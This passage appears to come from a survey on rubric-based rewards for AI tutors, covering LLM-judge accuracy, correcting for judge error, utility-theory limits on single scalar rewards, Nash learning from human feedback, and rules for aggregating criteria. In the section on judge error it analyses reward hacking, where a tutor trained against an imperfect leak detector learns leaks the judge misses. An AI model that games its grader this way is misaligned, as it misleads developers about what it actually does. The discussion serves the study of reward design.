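The gaps in these rubrics depend on the reference answers. If a model writes the reference answer to a student's question "I got 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, is that right?", it will often write a clear worked solution. A model that writes criteria from that solution would probably require the response to find a common denominator and reach 5/6, so the rubric would reward giving the student the answer.

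Criteria can also come from pairs of responses with a recorded preference. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a model a preferred response and a rejected one and ask it what explains the choice. They then discard any rubric that fails to predict the recorded preference. One prompt asked for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you". The model produced a hard rule, that the response should make the sentence negative, and broader principles, such as keeping the sentence's original meaning.

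This filter depends on the quality of the preferences. If raters chose the worked solution over the question about 2/5 and 1/2, the filter would discard a rubric that favoured the question. The model also has to guess the reasons for the raters' choices. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on separate criteria are enough to work out which response should win, but knowing the winner isn't enough to work out which criteria it met.

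### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues start from a gap in an ordinary rubric. A student asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses get full marks, although one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant.

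Their method, *online rubric elicitation*, looks for such differences during training. For each prompt, it uses eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. A second model lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the original rubric before the policy's next update.

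The researchers trained the same small model with several kinds of reward. On AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the small model won 39.5% of comparisons after training on model-written rubrics, 46.4% with human-written ones and 55.0% with human-written rubrics plus the new criteria. Training on a single overall rating from a judge gave 42.2%, so splitting quality into criteria didn't help on this test unless the criteria were good. Finding new criteria by comparing two responses also worked better than finding them in one response at a time, which gave 48.1%.

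They also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose the quality of a response is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter. Training on a rubric that contains only some of them pushes the policy in a somewhat wrong direction, and the error has an upper limit that grows with the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding missing criteria therefore lowers the limit. The argument assumes that quality is a weighted sum, which is doubtful for tutoring, where kindness can't make up for giving away the answer.

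The method takes more computation than a fixed rubric, because a model has to compare responses throughout training and the judge has more criteria to grade. It can also miss criteria that matter for tutoring, because its instructions require every new criterion to come from something in one of the two responses. If both versions of the policy always explain and never ask the student questions, no comparison will produce a criterion about asking them.

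### How accurate is the judge?

Even a good criterion is of little use if the judge applies it badly. Khan Academy, a non-profit with a widely used AI tutor called Khanmigo, has published unusually clear figures on this. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, compared three of its judges with human experts:

| What the judge looks for | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
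|---|---|---|---|
| The student is actively engaged | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| The tutor gives away the final answer | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| The conversation contains a maths error | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the judge wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of real cases that it misses. F1 combines the share of real cases that the judge catches with the share of its flags that are right, and it reaches 1 only if both shares are 100%.

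The maths judge missed 41% of the errors that experts found, and its F1 score implies that only a little over 60% of its flags were right. Khan Academy's judges checked correct maths less accurately than any other criterion, though nearly everyone would call it essential. The researchers call the result acceptable and plan to improve the judge with more labelled data.

The judge that checks whether the tutor gives away answers rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses 29% of leaks. Khan Academy tests new versions of the tutor for leaks on a set of 63 difficult conversations, all of which this judge flagged and a human expert confirmed. The set therefore probably lacks the kinds of leaks that the judge tends to miss.

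The Berkeley researchers report agreement as Cohen's *kappa*, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In HealthBench, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians agreed in about 78%, so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little below 0.4.

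In the Berkeley course, two people labelled tutor replies on the eight dimensions with an average kappa of 0.76. The judge, GPT-4.1, reached 0.65 with one of them and 0.44 with the other. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 interactions. Maurya and colleagues' annotators averaged 0.71 on the same dimensions after shared training. Those annotators, like Petukhova and Kochmar's, had backgrounds in computing and weren't required to be teachers. High agreement shows that people can apply the questions consistently, but experienced teachers might answer them differently.

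The choice of judge makes a large difference. Maurya and colleagues also tried two small models as judges, and on most dimensions their labels were negatively correlated with the human ones. Li and colleagues compared judges with people on 940 criteria. Kappa was 0.58 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 30 billion, and larger models did only slightly better. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had an average F1 of 0.709 across "met" and "not met" verdicts. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, and when they disagree this often, a better judge can't raise the score much. The judge in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, had an average F1 above 0.8.

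### Correcting for the judge's errors

If a developer knows how often a judge is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct the overall rate it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The judge's flags come from real leaks that it catches and clean replies that it flags by mistake, so

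observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

Khan Academy's judge for giving away answers has a false alarm rate of 0.03 and a miss rate of 0.29, so the bottom of the fraction is 0.68. If the judge flags 10% of replies before a change to the tutor and 4% afterwards, the true rate falls from 0.07/0.68, or about 10.3%, to 0.01/0.68, or about 1.5%. That is a fall of about 86%, while the judge's raw figures show a fall of 60%. After the change, roughly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, because few real leaks remain.

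Khan Academy adjusts its results for judge error with a related method. But when leaks are rare, the corrected figure is sensitive to the judge's false positive rate. An observed leak rate of 4% means a true rate of 1.5% if the false positive rate is 0.03, but 2.9% if it is 0.02 and zero if it is 0.04. Estimating the 1.5% to within one percentage point would take around 2,300 clean replies with human labels, according to Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Labelling more leaks would hardly help, because at such low rates nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate.

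The formula can also fail when the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates are. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates before and after the change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this kind of assumption fails. It scores a judge by adding the share of correct answers the judge accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects and subtracting one, so guessing scores zero. On a set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A difference like this distorts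 the result more when the judge is weaker.

Training makes a difference of this kind likely. Yu and colleagues write that a judge's systematic mistakes only add noise when it grades a fixed set of responses, but become an incentive in training. Suppose a tutor loses points whenever the judge flags a leak. The penalty works at first, because the judge flags 71% of leaks and only 3% of clean replies. But the judge misses some kinds of leak more often than others. It might catch "the answer is 5/6" nearly every time and rarely object to "now add 3/6 and 2/6". Training would then make the second kind more common.

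In the worst case, this could explain the entire fall from 10% to 4%. If the tutor still gave away the answer in 10.3% of replies, but in ways that the judge missed 87% of the time instead of 29%, the judge would report the same 4% and the corrected figure would still be 1.5%. Students can also shift the error rates, since Khan Academy finds that they soon discover new ways to coax out an answer. People have to label new replies from the trained tutor, including some that the judge passed, to find out what has changed.

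## Checking whether the criteria can be reduced to one number

Even a judge that never made mistakes would give several verdicts on each reply, and the developer has to combine them into one number for training. Ranking a short list of replies would only require numbers in the right order. In training, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because a language model samples its replies and training favours the highest average reward. A tutor that usually asks a good question will sometimes say something false, so its average reward depends on how much lower the false statement scores than the good question.

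Suppose a teacher ranks a good question above a plain hint, and a plain hint above a false statement. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, and so do 10, 2 and 1. One tutor always gives the hint, while another asks the good question half the time and says something false the other half. Both tutors average 2 under the first scores, but under the second scores the tutor that sometimes says false things averages 5.5 and the other still averages 2. At most one of these results can match how the teacher would compare the two tutors.

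### The conditions for a single number

In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a proof of exactly when suitable numbers exist. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply the result to the idea that every goal amounts to maximising a total of single-number rewards. For a teacher choosing between tutors, the proof requires four conditions:

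- Completeness. Given any two tutors, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity. If she finds tutor A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- Independence. If she prefers A to B, she still does when tutor C takes over the same share of each one's conversations.
- Continuity. If she prefers A to B and B to C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

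If her preferences meet all four conditions, and only then, we can score every outcome so that she always prefers the tutor with the higher average score. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof doesn't require the score to be a weighted sum of the criteria. For example, a rule under which giving away the answer cancels all other credit still produces a single number, even though it isn't a weighted sum.

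The four conditions also apply to whole conversations. Splitting a conversation's score into a separate reward for each reply requires a further condition, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) and Bowling and colleagues both show. The condition is roughly that the best way to continue can't depend on what has already happened. Tutoring violates this condition if the judge sees only one reply at a time, because giving the answer is a poor move before the student has tried but may be the best move after three failed hints. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each conversation once, at the end.

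Independence can fail when a developer sets a limit. Suppose she wants as many good hints as possible, provided the tutor leaks the answer in no more than 5% of conversations. Tutor A gives good hints in 60% of conversations and never leaks. Tutor B gives them in 90% but leaks in 10%, so she has to choose A. Now suppose she must give half of the conversations to tutor C, which never leaks and gives good hints in 50%. Mixing A with C gives good hints in 55% of conversations. Mixing B with C gives them in 70% and leaks in 5%, which is within the limit, so she now prefers B to A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show that goals with limits of this kind can't be reduced to a single reward. The developer could instead apply a fixed penalty for each leak, which satisfies independence but doesn't guarantee that leaks stay within the limit.

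### When nothing makes up for a false statement

Continuity fails for a teacher who thinks that no amount of encouragement makes up for telling a student something false. Suppose she prefers a true, encouraging reply to a true, neutral one, and prefers both to a false one. Continuity requires some mix of encouraging replies and false ones to be exactly as good to her as always giving neutral replies. But she prefers always giving neutral replies to any mix with false ones in it, even one in a million, and if no replies are false, she prefers the encouraging ones, so no mix leaves her indifferent.

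In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences meet the other three conditions, each outcome can be given a list of numbers instead of a single one. A person then compares options lexicographically, looking at the average of the second number only if the averages of the first are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies the case where one kind of outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs everything else, and proves that two numbers are then enough. The first depends on the probability of avoiding the unacceptable outcome, and the second on how good the acceptable outcomes are.

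A weighted sum can sometimes rank replies in the same order as a lexicographic rule. Suppose a reply should be true, leave the answer to the student and be encouraging, in that order of importance, and the developer gives these criteria weights of 4, 2 and 1. A true reply that fails the other two criteria scores 4, while a false reply that meets both scores 3. If the developer knows which criteria each reply meets, the sum ranks all eight possible combinations of verdicts in lexicographic order, with scores from 0 to 7.

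The weighted sum and the strict order can disagree once there is risk. Tutor X's replies are true only half the time, but they always leave the answer to the student and are always encouraging, so its average score is 0.5 × 4 + 2 + 1 = 5. Tutor Y's replies are true 60% of the time, but they always give the answer away and are never encouraging, so its average is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. X ranks higher under the weighted sum, but Y ranks higher under the strict order because its replies are true more often, which decides the ranking regardless of the other criteria.

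Both tutors are poor, but Y is probably the better choice. The developer's weights of 4, 2 and 1 make an encouraging tone worth a fall of 25 percentage points in the share of true replies, because 0.25 × 4 = 1. Few teachers would accept that trade, and she probably meant only to put truth first.

This doesn't show that the strict order is right, because a weighted sum with a large enough weight on truth would also pick Y. Y's chance of giving a true reply is 0.1 higher, and X scores 3 points higher on the other criteria, so any weight above 30 is enough. Suppose instead that Y's replies were true 50.1% of the time and X's 50%. The strict order would still pick Y, giving up 3 points on the other criteria for one more true reply in a thousand. A weighted sum would pick Y only if the weight on truth were above 3,000. For any weight, the two methods will disagree if the difference in truth is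 small enough.

The strict order is hard to accept for a tutor. Any specific remark about a student's work could be wrong, while "have another go" carries almost no risk of error, so a tutor that put truth strictly first would say as little as possible. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) gives a similar example in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. An emergency-room doctor could save more people by working 20 hours a day instead of 16, but she hasn't misjudged the value of life if she spends some of the extra four hours on good meals.

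A developer can look for the right weight by asking teachers how many extra false replies per thousand they would accept if every reply became encouraging. A teacher who would accept at most five gives truth about 200 times the weight of encouragement. One who would never accept any rejects continuity, but before she answers she should hear how vague the tutor might become to avoid false replies.

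In emergency medicine, the weight on getting the first step right may be so large that a weighted sum and a strict order give the same ranking for every difference a developer could measure. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that people may rarely have goals they refuse to trade off in practice, and that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. A strict order also needs some tolerance in training, because averages estimated from samples almost never tie exactly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) treats averages that are close enough as equal, so that the lower criteria can still have an effect.

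### When neither way of teaching is better

Completeness can fail even when no risk is involved. One tutor has the fractions student shade strips of paper until she sees why 2/5 can't be right. Another works through 1/4 + 1/2 with her and then lets her return to her own sum. An experienced teacher might say that neither lesson is better, but also deny that they are equally good.

We can test whether the teacher thinks the two lessons are equal by slightly improving the strips lesson, for example with clearer instructions. If the original lessons were exactly equal, the improved one would have to be better than the worked example. If she still says that neither is better, she didn't think the originals were equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's 1986 version, in which someone is choosing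 between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and making the legal career slightly better doesn't seem to settle the choice.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Perhaps one lesson is better but the teacher doesn't know which, and she might find out from a classroom trial. Or perhaps "better lesson" is vague, like "bald", with borderline cases where no fact settles whether one lesson is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from a true failure of comparison.

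Chang suggests that two things can be "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. A long line of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could connect the bad one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no small step along this line could make comparison with Mozart impossible, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

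Chang also insists that people always compare things in some respect. A teacher who can't say which of the two lessons is better teaching may still be able to say which would produce higher marks next week. A developer who needs a ranking can therefore ask a narrower question, but she won't learn from the answer which lesson is better overall.

Whichever account is right, an ordinary reward model will rank the lessons anyway. Suppose raters split evenly between the worked example and the original strips lesson, and also between the worked example and the improved strips lesson, but 90% prefer the improved strips lesson to the original. In the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means equal scores, so both strips lessons would need the same score as the worked example, and therefore the same score as each other, despite the 90% preference. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each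 pair, the closest fit predicts that the improved strips lesson beats the worked example 64% of the time, although raters split evenly, and beats the original strips lesson only 76% of the time, rather than 90%.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can represent a goal only if the goal makes every two outcomes comparable. In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that preferences that meet the other conditions of expected utility theory correspond to a set of scoring functions. One option is at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an average score.

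For example, a school might give each lesson marks out of ten for independent thinking and for clarity, and accept two ways of weighting them:

| Lesson | Thinking | Clarity | Score with 70% on thinking | Score with 70% on clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Improved strips | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Worked example | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The improved strips lesson beats the original on both scores. When either strips lesson is compared with the worked example, neither beats the other on both. The Bradley–Terry model couldn't fit this pattern.

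A developer could train only on comparisons where every acceptable weighting agrees, but someone still has to decide how the tutor teaches in the other cases, and inconsistent decisions can make the lessons worse. Suppose the developer replaces the improved strips lesson with the worked example because it is no worse. Later she replaces the worked example with the original strips lesson for the same reason. She now has a worse lesson than the one she started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with careers, and one common reply is that a person should commit to an option once she has chosen it. A developer could commit to one weighting for everyone, or let each teacher choose a style in the system instructions and reward the tutor for following it.

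### When preferences go round in a circle

Transitivity can fail if people compare replies by counting the criteria on which each one wins. Suppose three replies to the fractions student receive these marks, where 3 is best:

| Reply | Finding the mistake | Encouragement | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Reply A beats reply B on finding the mistake and on clarity. B beats reply C on finding the mistake and on encouragement. C beats A on encouragement and on clarity. To match all three results, a Bradley–Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible because it gives each reply a single score. If the three results are equally strong, its best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

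For a single teacher, this cycle is a reason to reconsider the method of comparison. Counting wins ignores their size, while adding up the marks gives each reply 6, so they tie. Bowling and colleagues hold that a coherent goal can't involve a cycle.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Three teachers who each care about only one criterion, a different one for each, could all have clear rankings, yet two out of three could prefer A to B, two out of three B to C, and two out of three C to A. Asking them to think again wouldn't remove the cycle, since none of them has made a mistake. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts the assumption that human feedback is transitive as a serious drawback of most theoretical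 work in the field.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a *preference model*. It reads two replies together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other, so it can record a two-thirds majority at every step of a cycle. But training then needs a new aim, because no reply beats all the others. They look for a policy that does as well as possible against its most difficult rival:

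best policy = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(people prefer π's reply to π′'s reply).

This turns training into a game like rock-paper-scissors. Two players each choose a policy, and the winner is the one whose reply people prefer. A player who always gives reply A loses two times in three to a player who always gives C. If a player instead picks among A, B and C with equal chances, no opponent can win more than half the time on average. Against A, for example, the mix wins half the time when it also gives A, a third of the time when it gives B and two-thirds of the time when it gives C. These average to one half. If both players use the mix, neither can gain by changing, so this is a *Nash equilibrium*. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that such an equilibrium always exists, even when the preferences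 contain cycles.

In training, the policy writes one reply and a rival writes another. In the main version of the method, the rival is a blend of the current policy and the model it started from. The policy's reward is its estimated probability of winning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty also ensures that there is only one equilibrium, and Munos and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method converges to it.

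In tests on summarising text, with a large language model choosing between summaries, one version of the method won about 60% of comparisons with a conventionally trained model. The researchers don't present this as proof that their method is better, because the two approaches relied on different learned models of people's preferences, which may have differed in quality. Later work has extended the approach, for example to diffusion models in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026).

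Training towards a Nash equilibrium differs most clearly from ordinary reward training when groups of people disagree. In an example adapted from Munos and colleagues, 35% of teachers prefer a question to a hint, 35% prefer a hint to an example, and 30% prefer an example to a question. Each group chooses at random between any other pair. A reward model would score the question slightly above the rest, so a policy that maximised only this score would always ask a question. The Nash equilibrium policy would ask a question 35% of the time, give an example 35% of the time and give a hint 30% of the time. If the 30% group grew to slightly more than a third, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to examples, while the equilibrium would barely change.

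It isn't obvious that a tutor should behave like this. Each group of teachers gets some of what it wants, but a student may get a question on Monday and an example on Tuesday for no reason connected to her needs. It might be better to find out which students need which kind of help.

The method also reproduces any flaws in people's preferences. If three in four raters prefer the worked solution to every alternative, the equilibrium is to always give the solution, apart from the pull toward the starting model. Nash learning can represent disagreement that a single score per reply would hide, but it still favors the replies raters prefer, even when those replies teach poorly.

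### Whether one reward is enough

These problems are part of a wider dispute about reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single numerical reward could give rise to every ability that people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. In a rich enough world, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. They wrote that one number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and that methods built for several objectives are solutions to special cases.

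In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also find the pebble collector alarming because it resembles a thought experiment in AI safety, in which a very capable machine whose only aim is to make paperclips uses up everything people need. They would rather give an agent several explicit objectives, including safety.

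Part of the mathematical case against using one number concerns weighted sums. Suppose one tutor scores 10 for clarity and 0 for making students think, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced tutor scores 4 and 4. All three are on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that can't be improved on one criterion without loss on another. However a developer splits the weight between the two criteria, one of the extreme tutors gets a weighted score of at least 5 and the balanced tutor gets 4, so no weighted sum will select the balanced tutor, even if every teacher wants it.

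This is a good reason to distrust weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out a single number. If the reward is the lower of a tutor's two marks, the balanced tutor scores 4 and the others score 0. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger argument from lexicographic orders, which no single number can represent in general. But that argument matters only to someone who would refuse every trade-off between the criteria, however small the risk.

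Their practical arguments apply more widely. Priorities change, and a system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt more quickly than one that has learned only from a total. Separate objectives also help explain a failure, as separate criteria in a rubric do. If a tutor upsets a student, the developer can check whether it misjudged the student's mood or judged it correctly and gave it too little weight.

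A tutor that keeps its objectives separate still has to choose between them, because it can send only one reply. Vamplew and colleagues accept this and propose that people review how the system trades off its objectives and adjust it when they disagree. Even Skalse and colleagues' method for strict priorities can work by adding the objectives together at each update, with weights that change as training proceeds. So an algorithm can use one number at each step even when no fixed number represents the goal.

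It makes sense for someone designing a tutor's reward to keep every verdict and treat the total as provisional. She can also test the total before training on it by describing pairs of imaginary tutors by how often they meet each criterion, asking teachers which tutor they would put in a classroom, and checking whether the reward favors the same one. For example, one tutor might be wrong once in 200 replies and always encouraging, and the other wrong once in 1,000 replies and always neutral. If the reward favors different tutors than the teachers do, new weights may fix it. If no weights can match the teachers' choices, she needs to find out whether the teachers disagree with each other or the criteria depend on each other in a way that a sum can't express. In the first case, she has to return to the question of whose standard the tutor should follow, and in the second, she needs a different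 aggregation rule.

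## Combining criteria into a training signal

Suppose a tutor is choosing between two replies to the student who thinks 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Reply A is "Great effort! So far you've added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5. I think you slipped when you added the top numbers. What is 1 + 1? Work that out again, then redo the sum." Reply B is "You added the tops and the bottoms separately, and that doesn't work for fractions. Draw 2/5 and 1/2 as strips and compare them."

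A judge applies six weighted criteria and gets every verdict right:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the mistake correctly | 3 | No | Yes |
| Doesn't leak the answer | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks a question | 1 | Yes | No |
| Encourages the student | 1 | Yes | No |
| Recaps her work so far | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gives her a next step | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Reply A is friendlier, but it has her check an addition she got right. Most teachers would probably choose B. Whether training favours B depends on the aggregation rule.

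### Adding up the weights

The most common rule is a weighted sum, scaled so that a perfect reply scores 1:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Reply A earns 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 points out of 10, and reply B earns 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Both get 0.7, so the training signal doesn't favor either.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this weighted sum with *holistic scoring*, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single mark from 1 to 10. They had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts. In the weighted sum, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", or common errors to avoid, 0.9.

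They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters. With holistic scoring, its relative gains over a model trained on a judge's marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. In a separate comparison, where the training prompts also came from HealthBench, the rubric raised the score from 23.9% to 35.9%. The model that judged HealthBench had also given the rewards, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. That can't easily explain the gain on GPQA Diamond, which has fixed answers.

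Holistic scoring also did better overall than the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues say "can be brittle". A holistic judge might notice that A's question and next step both rest on a wrong diagnosis, and give A 4 out of 10. But nobody can check how the judge arrived at 4, and another judge might weigh the same criteria differently.

A developer who wants to keep the sum could raise the weight of the diagnosis from 3 to 5. Reply B would then score 9/12, or 0.75, and A would score 7/12, or about 0.58. That settles this pair, but a weight on paper may not be the weight in training. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that when a judge gives graded scores, a criterion's real influence is

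influence = weight × (average score when the criterion is met − average score when it isn't).

Suppose the judge is poor at assessing diagnoses, giving right ones 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4, but good at detecting encouragement, giving 0.95 when it is present and 0.05 when it is absent. With the original weights, diagnosis has an influence of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and encouragement 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so encouragement affects the combined score more than a correct diagnosis does.

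Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap between responses can make rankings worse. In one test with a small judge, it lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because enlarging a small gap also enlarges the noise around it. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses.

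Even with a perfect judge, some balanced tutors can't be selected by any choice of weights, such as the one that scored 4 for clarity and 4 for making students think. The same can happen when tutors are scored on how often they meet each criterion. Suppose one tutor always diagnoses the mistake and always leaks the answer, another never does either, and a third diagnoses the mistake in 40% of its replies and avoids leaking the answer in 40%. One of the first two will have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights.

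Neither of those tutors ever writes a reply that meets both criteria. If the third tutor meets each criterion independently of the other, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of its replies meet both. A developer who wants those replies needs a rule that rewards meeting both criteria in the same reply.

### Vetoes, groups and prerequisites

The strictest such rule is a veto, such as the one that Yu and colleagues attach to essential criteria:

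reward = content gate × format gate × weighted sum.

The content gate is 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only half meets two of them, and 1 otherwise. The format gate is 0 if the response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. If diagnosis and not leaking are the essential criteria, reply A scores 0 and reply B's score stays at 0.7.

Models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for checkable final answers. The researchers changed several things at once, so the veto's share of the gain is unknown. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) attaches the veto to pitfalls instead, so one confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every other criterion. In *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, breaking a strict criterion gives a penalty score to only one part of the rubric,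 and the other parts still count.

Conjunctive grouping is milder than a full veto. The developer divides the criteria into groups, and each group earns its combined weight only if the reply meets every criterion in it:

reward = (total weight of the complete groups) / (total weight of all groups).

Suppose diagnosis, not leaking the answer and the next step form one group with a weight of 7, and the other three criteria count separately. Reply A fails the group and scores only 0.3, for its question, encouragement and recap. Reply B meets all three criteria in the group and scores 0.7. This grouping makes sense for teaching because a next step helps only if it follows from the right diagnosis, and a student who already has the answer has little reason to take that step.

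If a strict rule gives every reply to a prompt a score of zero, GRPO has no differences between them to learn from. A strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes, since one wrong verdict can cancel the credit from several correct ones. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule under which a criterion earned nothing unless the reply also met the criteria it depended on. The model trained with this rule scored 54.6 on a HealthBench subset, compared with 56.7 for training with an ordinary sum.

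Their own method, called GEAR, reduces the credit instead of cancelling it. For a criterion with one prerequisite,

adjusted score = judge's score × (q + (1 − q) × λ),

where q is the estimated probability that the reply meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.2 for strong prerequisites and 0.6 for weak ones. Suppose the judge gives a next step 0.9 but thinks the diagnosis behind it has only a 20% chance of being right. With a strong prerequisite, the next step's score falls to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32.

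If A's question and next step both depend strongly on the diagnosis, and the verdicts are yes or no, A's reward falls from 0.7 to 0.54. A keeps full credit for encouragement, which doesn't depend on finding the mistake. GEAR scored 62.9 on the same HealthBench subset, and the result was similar with a second model. For every prompt, the method needs a map of which criteria depend on which.

### A priority rule that can punish improvement

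A lexicographic reward, which puts the important criteria strictly first, is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small model to write research proposals, which a judge checks against nine criteria. Five are primary, such as whether the plan is feasible and whether the method could test the claim. The other four are secondary and cover layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper prints this rule:

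- If the proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets.
- Otherwise, the reward is the number of all criteria it meets.

This scheme is meant to give the model plenty to learn from early on and then concentrate on the primary criteria. But the reward can fall when the proposal improves. A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. If it also met a fourth primary criterion, it would earn only 4. A perfect proposal earns 5, so the highest reward goes to a proposal that fails two primary criteria.

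The same rule would go wrong for the tutor. If the two primary criteria are diagnosing the error and not giving away the answer, the threshold is one. Reply A earns 1 and reply B earns 2, which is the right order. But a reply that gets the diagnosis wrong, gives away the answer and meets the other four criteria earns 4, more than either.

*EvoIdeator*'s results don't show obvious damage. The evaluation judge found that the trained model met about 1.5 of the five primary criteria in its first drafts and 3.2 after revision with feedback, compared with 1.1 and 2.7 for the untrained model. Most first drafts were probably too weak to reach the threshold. If the software follows the printed formula, it would have given a stronger model an incentive to stop at three criteria.

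A developer can fix the rule by making each primary criterion worth more than all the secondary ones combined. If each primary criterion is worth five points and each secondary one is worth one, a reply that meets three primary and four secondary criteria scores 19, while a reply that meets four primary criteria and no secondary ones scores 20. Reply A then scores 9 and reply B scores 11. These weights rank individual replies correctly, but a weighted sum still allows trade-offs between primary and secondary criteria when outcomes are uncertain.

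### Setting a limit instead of a price

Sometimes a developer knows what failure rate she can accept but not how many points a failure should cost. She can then set a constraint, such as a wrong diagnosis in at most 10% of replies, and maximise the other criteria within it. A common way to train for this uses a penalty that moves:

reward = points for the other criteria − λ × (1 if the diagnosis is wrong, 0 if it is right).

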